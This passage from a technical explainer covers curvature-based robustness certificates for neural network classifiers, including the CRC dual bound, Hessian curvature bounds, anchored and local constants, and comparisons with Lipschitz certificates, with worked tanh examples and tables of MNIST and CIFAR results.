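Singla and Feizi state the range of the multiplier η as −1/M ≤ η ≤ −1/m, where m and M are separate lower and upper limits on the eigenvalues. Only the positive part matters for a correctly classified input, and its endpoint depends only on m, so strong upward curvature in the margin does not lower it. A certificate that uses m separately can therefore allow a larger multiplier than one that uses only K, if the margin curves less sharply downwards than upwards.

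The remaining task is to find the η between 0 and 1/K that maximizes d(η). Every local maximum of d(η) is a global maximum, because d(η) is a minimum of functions that are each linear in η. Let x_η be the point that attains this minimum for a given η. The derivative of d(η) is f(x_η), so the search raises η when the margin at x_η is positive and lowers it when the margin is negative. We write d* for the maximum of d(η) over the range.

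### When the answer is exact

If the search finds an η for which f(x_η) = 0, then x_η is a tie point. Half its squared distance from x equals d(η), which is a lower bound on that quantity for every tie point, so x_η is the nearest one. The certificate then equals the true distance, and x_η is the closest adversarial example against that rival. Checking whether the certificate is exact takes one evaluation of the margin at x_η.

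Otherwise, η reaches 1/K while the margin at x_η is still positive. A larger multiplier might move x_η to the boundary, but the expression may no longer be convex beyond 1/K. The dual value is still a valid lower bound, but the true distance is unknown.

Which of the two happens depends on how far away the boundary is. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum, so here x_η − x = −η∇f(x_η), and the distance from x to x_η is η times the slope at x_η. If x_η is the nearest tie point, then η equals the distance to the boundary divided by the slope there. Since η can be at most 1/K, the certificate is exact when the distance to the boundary is at most 1/K times the slope at the nearest tie point.

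The margin tanh(x) has slope 1 at its boundary, x = 0, and its curvature bound K is about 0.77, so its certificates are exact up to a distance of about 1.3. The required multiplier is 1 at x = 1, which is inside the allowed range, but it would be 2 at x = 2, which is outside.

Singla and Feizi measured how often the exactness check succeeded on MNIST, using fully connected networks with sigmoid activations. The regularised networks were trained with a penalty on the curvature bound.

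| Layers | Exact, no regularisation | Exact, curvature regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.24% | 44.17% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 22.59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 19.53% |

In a test set of 10,000 images, 0.01% is a single image, so without regularisation the check almost never succeeds beyond two layers. The regularised networks do far better, but the two-layer one still has no exact answer for more than half of the images. The exactness condition explains why success falls with depth and rises with regularisation. Curvature bounds usually grow with depth, which narrows the range of η, while regularisation reduces K, which widens it. The program has to use a computed upper bound in place of the true K, so some failures may come from a loose bound rather than the network's curvature.

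These experiments generally compare the predicted class only with the runner-up, so "exact" here refers to the distance to the boundary between those two classes, which may not be the nearest boundary.

CRC can still be useful in a deep network if it is applied only to the last few layers. Singla and Feizi do this in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) by replacing the final linear layer of a 1-Lipschitz network with a small fully connected network. Moving the input by less than R moves the 1-Lipschitz part's output by less than R, so a radius R that CRC certifies for the small network at that output is also valid for the whole network. A radius that is exact for the small network may not be exact for the whole network, because changing the input may not be able to move the 1-Lipschitz part's output to the nearest tie point. With the small network in place, ordinary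 accuracy was high but the certified radii were often very small, so they added curvature regularisation and adversarial training.

### The dual value and the closed formula

For the same K, the dual radius √(2d*) is at least as large as the closed-form radius R. Let η = R/(g + KR), which is at most 1/K. Replacing the true margin in the dual expression with the parabola f − gr − Kr²/2 gives a function of r alone, which is smallest at r = R. The parabola is zero there, so the minimum is ½R². The true margin is never below the parabola, so d(η) is at least ½R², and √(2d*) is at least R.

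The gain comes from regions where the true margin stays above the parabola. If the margin falls along the parabola in some direction, the two radii are equal.

CRC as Singla and Feizi define it, however, is a different number. Their definition takes the distance from x to the minimiser x_η at the best η, and their algorithm returns that minimiser, not the dual value. When the exactness check succeeds, the two agree. When it fails, the dual value is

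d* = ½‖x_η − x‖² + f(x_η)/K,

and the distance to x_η leaves out the last term. That distance is still a valid certificate, because the omitted term is positive, but it can be very small. The table compares the three radii for the margin tanh(x).

| Input | True distance | Closed formula | Dual radius √(2d*) | Distance to minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 2 | 2 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 0.11 |
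| x = 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.0002 |

The values in the last column fall sharply because, once η has stopped at 1/K, the distance from the input to the minimiser equals the slope at the minimiser divided by K. Where the slope is small, the minimiser hardly moves from the input, however large the margin is, even though these are the inputs on which curvature should help most. A large K makes the problem worse, since this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/K, while the radius from the closed formula shrinks only in proportion to 1/√K.

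The remedy needs no further optimisation, because a program that already has x_η can evaluate the margin f(x_η) and report the radius √(‖x_η − x‖² + 2f(x_η)/K). For inputs that fail the exactness check, published CRC radii are therefore smaller than the radii the same calculation can certify, and they can be smaller than those given by the closed formula.

The closed formula has two practical advantages that the inequality between the two radii doesn't reflect. It needs one gradient per rival, whereas CRC needs a new gradient for every step of the inner minimisation and repeats that minimisation for each η it tries. The closed formula can also use an anchored K, which may be much smaller than the global one. The dual can't simply do the same, because its convexity argument requires a curvature limit at every point the solver might visit. The closed formula with an anchored K may therefore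 certify a larger radius than the dual with a global K.

An iterative solver can also produce unsound certificates. Stopping the search over η early only makes the radius smaller, since √(2d(η)) is valid for any η in the range. Stopping the inner minimisation early is unsafe, because the value it returns is above the true minimum and the resulting radius may be too large. If the certificate uses the distance from x to the minimiser instead, overshooting the best η is also unsafe, because the minimiser may then lie beyond the boundary and its distance from x is no longer a lower bound on the distance to the boundary.

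### The worst point in a ball

Instead of asking how far away the boundary is, a program can fix a radius ρ and look for the lowest margin within that distance of x. Singla and Feizi treat this attack problem with the same tools. Its dual expression is

f(x′) + (η/2)(‖x′ − x‖² − ρ²), with η ≥ 0.

For points inside the ball, the second term is zero or negative. The minimum of the expression over all x′ is therefore at most the lowest margin in the ball. If this minimum is positive, the rival class scores lower at every point in the ball, so the input has a certified radius of at least ρ.

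This time the squared distance offsets the margin's downward curvature when η is at least K. Dividing the expression by η gives the distance problem's expression with multiplier 1/η, minus the constant ρ²/2. The two expressions therefore have the same minimisers, and η ≥ K corresponds to a multiplier of at most 1/K in the distance problem.

If the minimiser lies at distance ρ, the second term vanishes and the minimiser has the lowest margin in the ball, so it is provably the strongest attack within that radius. The sign of its margin then determines whether the input is robust against that rival at radius ρ. Singla and Feizi also use these worst points for adversarial training. If the best η is K and the minimiser lies inside the ball, the program gives only a lower bound on the margin.

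Entesari and colleagues give a closed formula for attacks as well. Straight down the gradient, the margin after a distance r is at most f − gr + Kr²/2, because the slope can flatten out only so fast. This upper bound reaches zero at

r = (g − √(g² − 2Kf))/K,

provided that g² is at least 2Kf. A tie point must exist within that distance, so the formula gives an upper limit on the distance to the boundary without running an attack. For tanh at x = 0.3, where the boundary is 0.3 away, the two closed formulas place it between 0.28 and 0.38.

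The condition on g² restricts attack certificates to inputs with a steep slope and a small margin. In a six-layer CIFAR-10 network that Entesari and colleagues trained for low curvature, 808 of the roughly 5,600 correctly classified test images had an attack certificate. An input where the slope is zero never has one, because the margin might stay constant around it.

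## Computing an upper bound on a network's curvature

The curvature constant K must bound the eigenvalues of the margin's Hessian at every input. A method similar to backpropagation can compute the Hessian, but only at one input at a time. Singla and Feizi therefore start from a formula for the Hessian that separates the fixed weights from the quantities that vary with the input. They can then replace each varying quantity with its worst possible value.

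### One term per hidden layer

A linear layer has no curvature, because its output changes at the same rate everywhere. All of a network's curvature comes from its activations. Take a hidden neuron with input v and output u = σ(v), where σ is the activation function. The chain rule for second derivatives gives

Hessian of u = σ″(v) ∇v∇vᵀ + σ′(v) · (Hessian of v).

The first part is the curvature that the neuron adds because σ is curved. It lies only along the gradient ∇v, because the matrix ∇v∇vᵀ has one nonzero eigenvalue, the squared length of ∇v, in that direction. The second part is the curvature from earlier layers, multiplied by the slope of σ. Since v is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, the same formula applies to each of those outputs in turn. The process stops at the first layer, where v is linear in the network's input and has no curvature.

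Adding up all the new curvature gives

Hessian of f = sum over hidden neurons j of (∂f/∂u_j) σ″(v_j) ∇v_j∇v_jᵀ.

Here ∂f/∂u_j is the rate at which the margin changes with neuron j's output, whose effect passes through all the later layers. Grouping the neurons by layer gives one term per hidden layer.

A neuron's contribution to the curvature depends on how strongly the neuron affects the margin, how sharply its activation function σ bends, and how strongly the input affects its pre-activation v. The contribution is proportional to the square of the last factor. If v changes twice as fast with the input, the slope of σ also changes twice as fast, and each change in that slope has twice the effect on the margin's gradient. This squaring is the main reason curvature bounds grow faster with depth than Lipschitz bounds.

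### Networks with one hidden layer

In a two-layer network, ∇v_j is row j of the first weight matrix, and ∂f/∂u_j is the difference d_j between the two classes' output weights for neuron j. Both are fixed after training, so only σ″(v_j) depends on the input.

To bound the curvature from above, Singla and Feizi replace σ″(v_j) with its largest possible value where d_j is positive and its smallest possible value where d_j is negative. The sum is then a fixed matrix, and its largest eigenvalue M is an upper bound on the curvature at every input. The opposite choices give a second matrix, whose smallest eigenvalue m is a lower bound. The curvature bound K is the larger of M and −m.

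The small network used earlier to compare Lipschitz bounds can also illustrate curvature bounds if we replace its ReLUs with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. The first layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the second layer halves the first and doubles the second. The margin of the first output over the second therefore has output weights ½ and −2. The second derivative of softplus lies between 0 and ¼, so the first neuron contributes a curvature between 0 and ½ × ¼ × 2² = ½ along the first coordinate, and the second contributes between −2 × ¼ × (½)² = −⅛ and 0 along the second. This gives M = ½ and m = −⅛.

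In this example, the multiplier in the dual certificate can be as large as 8 with separate limits, but only 2 with K alone. Separate limits don't help for tanh and sigmoid, because the minimum and maximum of their second derivatives have the same magnitude, so M always equals −m.

The limits are exact here because each neuron can take its worst value independently of the other. In larger networks, the bound still assumes that all neurons take their worst values at once, but this may be impossible. For example, Singla and Feizi's MNIST networks have 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer but only 784 input pixels, so the neurons' inputs cannot all vary independently.

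### Deeper networks

With more than one hidden layer, the gradients ∇v_j and the effects ∂f/∂u_j also vary with the input, because they depend on the slopes of other activations. Singla and Feizi bound the gradients and the effects separately. Let s₁ be the largest slope of the activation function and s₂ its largest second derivative in absolute value. For tanh, s₁ = 1 and s₂ ≈ 0.77.

On the input side, the program computes r_k for each hidden layer k, starting with r₁ = ‖W₁‖, the spectral norm of the first weight matrix, and then using r_k = s₁‖W_k‖r_{k−1}. Each r_k is the product Lipschitz bound for the part of the network up to layer k's activations.

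On the output side, the effect of a neuron in the last hidden layer is exactly d_j. To move back one layer, the program replaces every weight with its absolute value, adds up the effects along all the connections, and multiplies by s₁. Let t_k be the largest effect that this calculation allows for any neuron in layer k. For a network with n layers, and so n − 1 hidden ones, the curvature bound is

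K ≤ s₂ (r₁²t₁ + r₂²t₂ + … + r_{n−1}²t_{n−1}).

The formula depends only on the weights and the two chosen classes, so one calculation works for every input with that pair of classes. Singla and Feizi compute the spectral norms with 25 steps of power iteration, and the resulting K is a valid upper bound only if the iteration has converged by then.

The bound is easy to work out by hand for a network with one input, one tanh neuron per hidden layer and every weight equal to 2. With three layers, the network computes 2 tanh(2 tanh(2x)). The first hidden neuron has r₁ = 2 and t₁ = 4, and the second has r₂ = 4 and t₂ = 2. The bound is therefore 0.77 × (4 × 4 + 16 × 2) = 0.77 × 48, or about 37. The table gives the same calculation for other depths, along with the true maximum curvature when the network has no biases.

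| Layers | Lipschitz bound, weights 2 | Curvature bound, weights 2 | True maximum curvature, weights 2 | Curvature bound, weights 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 8 | 37 | 27 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 172 | 108 | 2.3 |

With weights of 2, each added layer doubles the Lipschitz bound and, in a deep network, roughly quadruples the curvature bound. For n layers, the Lipschitz bound is 2ⁿ and the curvature bound is 0.77 × (4ⁿ − 2 × 2ⁿ), so in a deep network the curvature bound is close to 0.77 times the square of the Lipschitz bound. With weights of 1, the Lipschitz bound stays at 1 and the curvature bound grows linearly, by 0.77 per hidden layer.

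The Lipschitz bound is exact in this example because every tanh has slope 1 at x = 0. With three or more layers, the curvature bound is too high because it uses both the largest slope and the largest absolute second derivative of each tanh, even though the second derivative is zero where the slope is largest.

### The measured gap

In a network with one neuron per layer, the curvature bound is at most 1.6 times too high at these depths. Wide networks add two more sources of error. The product of spectral norms is a loose Lipschitz bound, and the formula squares it. Taking absolute values on the output side also discards any cancellation between positive and negative weights. Suppose a layer of 1,024 neurons has an orthogonal weight matrix in which every weight is 1/32 or −1/32. The layer never lengthens a vector, but replacing its weights with their absolute values gives a matrix that turns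 a vector of ones into a vector of 32s. A stack of such layers can therefore multiply t_k by 32 per layer, even though a neuron's true effect on the margin does not grow.

Singla and Feizi compared their upper bound with a lower bound on MNIST. For the lower bound, they computed the Hessian at the test images, took the largest eigenvalue for each pair of correct class and runner-up class, and averaged these eigenvalues over the pairs. The table shows networks trained with their adversarial method but without a curvature penalty.

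| Layers | Sigmoid, lower bound | Sigmoid, upper bound | Tanh, lower bound | Tanh, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 12.8 | 108 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 3,295 | 134 | 17,768 |
| 4 | 87 | 343,582 | 914 | 37,148,156 |

For the sigmoid networks, the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound rises with depth from 10 to about 170 and then to almost 4,000. For the four-layer tanh network, it exceeds 40,000. The lower bounds also rise with depth, so the deeper networks are more curved, but the upper bounds rise far faster.

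The ratio somewhat overstates the error in the upper bound, because the true maximum may lie at an input that is not a test image, which would make the lower bound too low. Even if the upper bound is 4,000 times too high, the closed-form radius shrinks by at most a factor of 63, the square root of 4,000. A small penalty on the bound during training reduced the four-layer sigmoid network's upper bound to 10.2 and its lower bound to 1.7, a ratio of 6.

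### Combining layers one at a time

Entesari and colleagues reach a bound by a different route that never writes out the Hessian. They bound the curvature of two functions in sequence from the constants of each. If an inner function feeds its output to an outer one, then

K(both) ≤ L(outer) · K(inner) + K(outer) · L(inner)².

For a function with several outputs, K is the Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the combined function is the outer Jacobian times the inner one. Suppose the input moves by a distance of 1. The inner Jacobian changes by at most K(inner), and multiplying by the outer Jacobian enlarges this change by at most a factor of L(outer). The outer function's input moves by at most L(inner), so the outer Jacobian changes by at most K(outer) · L(inner). Multiplying by the inner Jacobian enlarges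 that change by at most another factor of L(inner), giving K(outer) · L(inner)².

To bound a whole network, the program treats the layers it has already processed as the inner function and the next layer as the outer one. At each step it updates a Lipschitz constant and a curvature constant. In the three-layer example with weights of 2, each tanh layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a curvature constant of 0.77 × 2² = 3.08. The running curvature constant is therefore 3.08 after the first layer and 2 × 3.08 + 3.08 × 2² = 18.5 after the second. The final linear layer doubles this to 37, the same value as before.

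The two methods agree here because, with a single neuron per layer, there are no terms to cancel. In wider networks, the layer-by-layer method can benefit from any improvement in the Lipschitz constants. For example, Entesari and colleagues use LipLT instead of the plain product. The formula squares L(inner), so halving it quarters the term that contains it.

The program also needs the curvature constant of each layer. In a layer that applies weights W and then an activation, the slope of neuron j's activation changes by at most s₂ times the change in that neuron's input. Row j of the layer's Jacobian is row j of W multiplied by that slope, so a long row magnifies the change. Combining the rows gives a curvature constant of s₂‖TW‖, where T is the diagonal matrix of W's row lengths. This constant is never larger than the simpler bound s₂ × (length of the longest row) × ‖W‖, and it can be smaller.

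Neither method gives the smaller bound on every network. Suppose 100 tanh neurons each read a different input, and the margin is the sum of their outputs. No neuron affects the margin more than any other, so Singla and Feizi's formula gives 0.77, the exact value. The layer-by-layer rule gives 7.7 because it multiplies by the final sum's Lipschitz constant, √100 = 10. Applying another bound from the same paper to the neurons and the sum as a single block also gives 0.77.

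Entesari and colleagues compared the two curvature bounds on a six-layer MNIST network, using Singla and Feizi's solver to obtain the radii in both cases so that only K differed. Their own bound gave larger certified radii. They had trained the network with curvature regularisation, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the bounds compare on a network trained without it.

### Other kinds of layer

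Singla and Feizi bound one margin at a time, while the layer-by-layer method also bounds the whole vector of logits. As with Lipschitz constants, a margin's curvature constant is at most √2 times that of the vector. Bounding the margin directly, using the difference between the two classes' output weights, takes more work but can give a smaller K.

A residual layer has the form Hx + Gσ(Wx), where H, G and W are matrices and Hx carries the input past the activation. Hx is linear, so it adds no curvature of its own, and the layer's curvature constant is at most s₂ × ‖G‖ × ‖W‖ × (length of the longest row of W). H still affects the layer's Lipschitz constant, which affects how curvature from other layers accumulates.

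Singla and Feizi note that a convolution is a matrix multiplication, so their Hessian formula covers convolutional layers directly. Entesari and colleagues object that writing out the matrix would take too much computation. The first layer of one of their CIFAR-10 networks has 32 filters of size 3 × 3 over three colour channels, or 864 weights. The equivalent matrix has 32,768 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 100 million entries, nearly all zero. The layer-by-layer method needs only the matrix's spectral norm and its largest row norm. Power iteration finds the spectral norm by running the convolution itself, and the largest row norm can be computed from the filters because the rows repeat them.

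The layer-by-layer method also works for activations that lack a second derivative at some points, as long as the first derivative is Lipschitz. Entesari and colleagues give the example of ELU, which is linear for positive inputs, exponential for negative ones, and has no second derivative at zero. When its scale parameter is 1, the slope is continuous at zero and the method applies. With any other value, the slope jumps at zero, as it does for ReLU, so no finite K exists.

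### When every layer is 1-Lipschitz

If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, all the Lipschitz factors in the composition rule are at most 1, so the network's curvature bound is the sum of the layers' curvature constants. The bound is also faster to compute, because most of the computation normally goes into the Lipschitz constants of the partial networks, which are now known in advance.

Orthogonal weight matrices also keep the individual terms small. Each row of such a matrix has Euclidean norm at most 1, so ‖TW‖ is at most 1 and each tanh layer adds at most 0.77. For a network with ten hidden layers, K is therefore at most 7.7, whatever the network's width. This bound grows linearly with depth, as K does in the one-neuron network with weights of 1.

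A similar bound comes from control engineering. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train networks to represent Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is like an energy that falls along every trajectory of a system, and finding one proves that the system settles near its target state. To check that the learned function falls everywhere, they need an upper bound on its curvature.

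Their networks have an overall Lipschitz constant of γ and hidden layers of the form Uσ(Wx + b), where U and W are weight matrices and b is a bias. They start from the same sum over hidden layers as Singla and Feizi, but use the known Lipschitz constants to bound the input and output sides. For each output of the network this gives

K ≤ γ^(3/2) × the sum over hidden layers of s₂‖C^(1/2)W‖²,

where C is a diagonal matrix that holds the lengths of the columns of U. A neuron with a short column has little influence on the next layer and so adds little to the bound. For layers in which U is the identity and W is orthogonal or has a spectral norm of 1, the sum is at most s₂ times the number of hidden layers.

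The exponent is 3/2 because of where the network applies its scaling. Wei and colleagues multiply by √γ before the first layer and again after the last. The Hessian scales with the square of the first factor and linearly with the second, which gives γ^(3/2) in total. The exponent would be 1 if all the scaling were at the output and 2 if it were all at the input.

Singla and Feizi's bound for ordinary networks grew much faster with depth than the new bound did for networks with orthogonal layers. Both were tested on randomly initialised tanh networks with two inputs, 16 neurons per hidden layer and two to five layers. Because the formula and the network both changed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the formula and how much from the constrained weights.

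A loose K also does less harm in this setting than in image classification. Wei and colleagues verify their functions by dividing the state space into boxes and bounding the function in each one. Halving a box's width in every direction divides the error from curvature by four, so the proof can still succeed with a loose bound if it uses more boxes. In the worst case, however, the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits pendulums and robot arms but not images with thousands of pixel values.

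### Anchored constants

The closed formula for the curvature radius can use an anchored constant instead of the global K. In an anchored constant, one of the two compared points is fixed at the input x, while the other ranges over the whole space. For tanh, Entesari and colleagues give an anchored Lipschitz constant of about 0.58 at x = 2, compared with a global constant of 1.

The same idea also reduces the curvature constant. For tanh at x = 5, the anchored constant is about 0.20, while the global one is about 0.77. With the anchored constant, the closed formula certifies a radius of about 3.1 for the one-dimensional margin tanh(x), instead of 1.6. This is close to the 3.2 obtained by searching for the best ball around the input, and it requires no search.

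The anchored constant for a single neuron solves an equation that has no closed-form solution. Entesari and colleagues solve it numerically in advance for a grid of inputs and then look up the answer. Between grid points, the lookup must round up so that the result remains a valid upper bound.

For layers in sequence the composition rule becomes

K(both, at x) ≤ L(outer) · K(inner, at x) + ‖J(x)‖ · K(outer, at the inner output) · L(inner, at x),

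where J(x) is the inner function's Jacobian at x. In place of L(inner)², the rule now has the inner function's actual slope at x times its anchored Lipschitz constant. If the earlier layers are nearly flat at this input, the second term becomes small. L(outer) remains global, because the derivation needs the slope of the outer function at the unknown second point.

On fully connected MNIST networks of several depths, the average anchored bound over the test images was well below the global bound for both the Lipschitz constant and the curvature. Anchored bounds must be computed separately for each input, whereas a global K serves the whole test set. Anchoring also enlarges the Lipschitz radius, so a fair comparison between the two certificates has to use it for both or for neither.

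### Local curvature bounds

A local bound restricts both points to a ball around the input, which narrows the possible values of σ″. Within a ball of radius ρ, the input to first-layer neuron j differs from its value at the centre by at most ρ times the Euclidean norm of the neuron's weight row. If a tanh neuron's input stays between 1 and 2, its second derivative lies between −0.64 and −0.14, compared with −0.77 and 0.77 globally. The second derivative is also always negative on this interval, so the neuron can curve the margin in only one direction.

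For two-layer networks, Singla and Feizi use these narrower ranges in their eigenvalue bound. They first compute a certificate from the global bound and use its radius as the radius of the ball. The smaller K for that ball gives a larger certificate, whose radius they use for the next ball, and they repeat this five times. The table shows the mean certified radius on MNIST for sigmoid networks.

| Training | Global bound | Local bound |
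|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5013 | 0.5847 |
| Adversarial, no curvature penalty | 1.0011 | 1.1741 |
| Adversarial, penalty 0.01 | 1.5705 | 1.6047 |
| Adversarial, penalty 0.02 | 1.6720 | 1.6831 |

The local bound increased the mean radius by about 17% in the two networks trained without a curvature penalty, but by only 2% and 1% in the other two. It also raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 54.17% to 58.06% under standard training.

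As with local Lipschitz bounds, the valid radius is the smaller of the new certificate and the ball's radius. The published description omits this necessary check. The certificate and the ball's radius become equal if the repetitions converge, but five rounds don't guarantee convergence.

For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi tried using the largest local slope and second derivative across all neurons in all layers, but found no significant improvement. This is probably because each hidden layer has 1,024 neurons, and a single neuron near its worst case brings the maximum back to its global value. Entesari and colleagues' layer formula can avoid this because it also works with a separate limit on each neuron's second derivative. A neuron in a nearly linear part of its activation function then contributes little, regardless of the other neurons.

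## When the curvature radius exceeds the Lipschitz radius

Once a program has upper bounds on L and K, it can compute both radii, and the margin f and the local slope g decide which is larger. The curvature certificate allows the margin to fall by at most gr + Kr²/2 over a distance r. For one rival class, the curvature radius is therefore at least f/L exactly when a path of length f/L uses up no more than the whole margin:

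g(f/L) + K(f/L)²/2 ≤ f.

Dividing by f and rearranging gives the crossover condition,

K ≤ 2L(L − g)/f.

When the two sides are equal, the two radii are equal, and for any larger K the Lipschitz radius is larger. The right side is never negative, because the slope at any input can't exceed L.

If f = 1, L = 2 and g = 0.5, the right side is 6 and the Lipschitz radius is 0.5 for every K. The curvature radius is 0.78 for K = 2, 0.50 for K = 6 and 0.29 for K = 20.

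### Flat inputs and large margins

The worst-case slope in the curvature certificate is g + Ks after a distance s. It starts below L and reaches L at s = (L − g)/K. Up to that point the curvature certificate loses margin more slowly than the Lipschitz certificate, and beyond it more quickly. It has lost its whole lead at twice that distance, so the crossover condition is the same as

f/L ≤ 2(L − g)/K.

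The curvature radius thus exceeds the Lipschitz radius only when the Lipschitz radius is fairly small compared with (L − g)/K.

The input has to be in a flat region, where g is well below L. If g rises from 0.5 to 1.9 in the example, the largest admissible K drops from 6 to 0.4. A larger margin f also requires a smaller K, because a longer path gives the slope more room to grow. With g at 0.5, tripling f lowers the limit on K from 6 to 2. The two requirements conflict if the margin keeps growing away from the boundary, but not if it levels off. For the margin tanh(x), f never exceeds 1 and g goes to zero, so the limit approaches 2 far from the boundary, well above the actual K of about 0.77.

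The possible gain is also limited. The curvature radius can't exceed f/g, so it is at most L/g times the Lipschitz radius. In the example, L/g is 4.

Curvature can add little to the Lipschitz certificate for networks that preserve gradient length, since their slope is close to L almost everywhere. Training for a small L may have a similar effect on ordinary networks. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) suggest in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that it can make a network's slope more uniform, which would bring its local Lipschitz constants close to the global one. They use this to defend global Lipschitz bounds, but it is equally a reason not to add curvature to them.

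For a 1-Lipschitz tanh network with orthogonal layers, ten of them hidden, the curvature bound for the logits is 7.7. Bounding a margin through the logits multiplies both L and K by √2, and this factor cancels in the condition. The curvature radius is then larger only where the Lipschitz radius is below 0.26 × (1 − g/L), which is 0.13 if g is half of L.

Rescaling the logits changes neither radius, because f, g, L and K all scale by the same factor. A small K therefore means little on its own, since a network can get one by shrinking its outputs. The condition is easier to compare between networks when written with ratios that don't depend on scale:

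Kf/L² ≤ 2(1 − g/L).

### Loose and anchored constants

The comparison uses computed bounds, so it depends on how tight they are. Suppose the true Lipschitz constant L in the example is 2, but the best bound we can compute is 4. The Lipschitz radius then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the limit on K rises from 6 to 28. With K = 20, the curvature radius of 0.29 is now larger, although the exact value of L would certify 0.5. A larger curvature radius may therefore reflect a loose Lipschitz bound.

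A loose Lipschitz bound also inflates K, because the composition rule for curvature squares the Lipschitz constants of the earlier layers. If the bound on L is k times too high and the bound on K is k² times too high, both radii shrink by a factor of k at an input with zero slope, and the margin at which they are equal does not change. The chain of single tanh neurons with weights of 2 behaves much like this. Its curvature bound is always below 0.77L², so at an input with zero slope the curvature radius is larger whenever the margin f is below 2.6. The margin of that network never exceeds 2, so the curvature radius is larger at all such inputs, at every depth. The curvature certificate does worse on wide networks, because their curvature bounds also ignore the cancellation between positive and negative weights.

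Fixing one of the two compared points at the input gives anchored constants, which can reverse the result. The table shows them applied to the margin tanh(x).

| Input | Lipschitz, global | Curvature, global | Lipschitz, anchored | Curvature, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | 0.96 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.83 |
| x = 5 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 3.38 | 3.15 |

At x = 5, the curvature radius is 61% larger than the Lipschitz radius when both use global constants, and 7% smaller when both use anchored ones. The anchored curvature radius is three times the global Lipschitz radius, but nearly all of that difference comes from the anchoring.

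### Several rival classes

A classifier's certified radius is the smallest over all rivals, and the rival that sets it may differ between the two certificates. Entesari and colleagues therefore compare each rival's curvature with the overall Lipschitz radius R. The overall curvature radius is at least R exactly when every rival i satisfies

K_i ≤ 2(f_i − g_iR)/R².

For any rival whose own Lipschitz radius is larger than R, this condition is easier to satisfy than the single-rival condition. Let rival A have f = 1, L = 2, g = 0.5 and K = 2, as before, and let rival B have f = 3, L = 3, g = 1 and K = 10. B fails the single-rival condition because its Lipschitz radius is 1 and its curvature radius is 0.68. But A limits the overall Lipschitz radius to 0.5, which is smaller than the overall curvature radius of 0.68.

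A program can certify a still larger radius by taking the larger of the two radii for each rival, then the minimum over rivals. For A the larger is the curvature radius, 0.78, and for B it is the Lipschitz radius, 1. The certified radius is therefore 0.78, more than either method certifies alone.

Entesari and colleagues report that the condition held for every test image on a six-layer fully connected CIFAR-10 network. They trained the network with a penalty on the curvature bound and no separate term for the Lipschitz constant, which favours the curvature certificate.

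### Estimates from sampled slopes and curvatures

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, compared the two formulas using estimates rather than computed bounds. They had already derived the closed formula for the curvature radius, with K replaced by the largest curvature in a ball around the input and the result capped at the ball's radius. CLEVER is a robustness score that estimates the steepest slope near an input by sampling points around it and using extreme value theory to extrapolate to the maximum. Weng and colleagues estimated the largest curvature in the same way, then put the slope and curvature estimates into their respective formulas.

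One experiment used a seven-layer convolutional tanh network with 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR images. For each image, the curvature-based and Lipschitz-based scores were both computed against the runner-up class, a random class and the least likely class.

| Rival class | Lipschitz score larger | Curvature score larger | Average distance found by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 18% of images | 82% of images | 0.101 |
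| Random | 76% | 24% | 0.264 |
| Least likely | 54% | 46% | 0.310 |

These scores are estimates, not certificates, because sampling can miss the steepest or most curved point. But because they come from sampling, loose bounds don't distort the comparison. The curvature score did best against the runner-up, the class with the smallest margin, as the crossover condition would suggest. In the runner-up cases where it exceeded the Lipschitz score, it was 58% higher on average. The margin can't be the whole explanation, since the curvature score did better against the least likely class than against a random one. Slopes and curvatures also differ between classes, and the paper doesn't report them separately.

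### A joint certificate

A program that has both L and K can combine them. At distance s along a straight path from the input, the curvature bound limits the slope to at most g + Ks, and the Lipschitz bound limits it to at most L. The margin therefore falls no faster than min(L, g + Ks) per unit of distance. Integrating this rate along the path gives a joint certificate.

The slope bound reaches L at s = (L − g)/K, by which point the margin can have fallen by at most (L² − g²)/(2K). If f is no larger than this, the joint radius is just the curvature radius. Otherwise the rest of the margin falls at rate L, and the joint radius is

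f/L + (L − g)²/(2KL).

In the example with f = 1, L = 2 and g = 0.5, the joint radius is 0.78, 0.59 and 0.53 for K = 2, 6 and 20. It is never smaller than either separate radius, because the capped slope never exceeds either L or g + Ks. At K = 6, where the two separate radii are equal, the joint radius is 19% larger.

The second term of the formula is the extra radius gained while the slope along the path is still below L. It doesn't depend on f, so a larger margin doesn't increase it. It is proportional to 1/K, so a very loose curvature bound leaves a joint radius barely above f/L. If K is 1,000 in the example, the gain is about 0.0006.

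*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) proves that, within distance R of an input, a function's output can change by at most the integral of L_t from t = 0 to t = R, where L_t is a Lipschitz constant for the ball of radius t around that input. The joint certificate follows by setting L_t = min(L, g + Kt).

Zhang and colleagues instead compute L_t directly, by bounding every entry of the network's Jacobian over the ball. Their method also works for ReLU networks, which have no finite K. For robustness certificates, they computed L_t at 30 ball sizes and used the value at the outer edge of each interval so that the sum could not be too small. Computing one L_t for a ten-layer CIFAR network took 10.5 seconds on a single processor core, so computing 30 would take about five minutes. The joint formula needs only f, g, L and K, but its values for L_t may be much larger than theirs.

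The cap L must bound the slope at every point on the path. An anchored Lipschitz constant isn't enough, because it bounds only the average slope between the input and another point. For tanh at x = 5, the anchored constant is about 0.30, but the slope reaches 1 at the boundary, x = 0. The joint certificate can still use an anchored K, as long as L is valid globally or throughout the ball.

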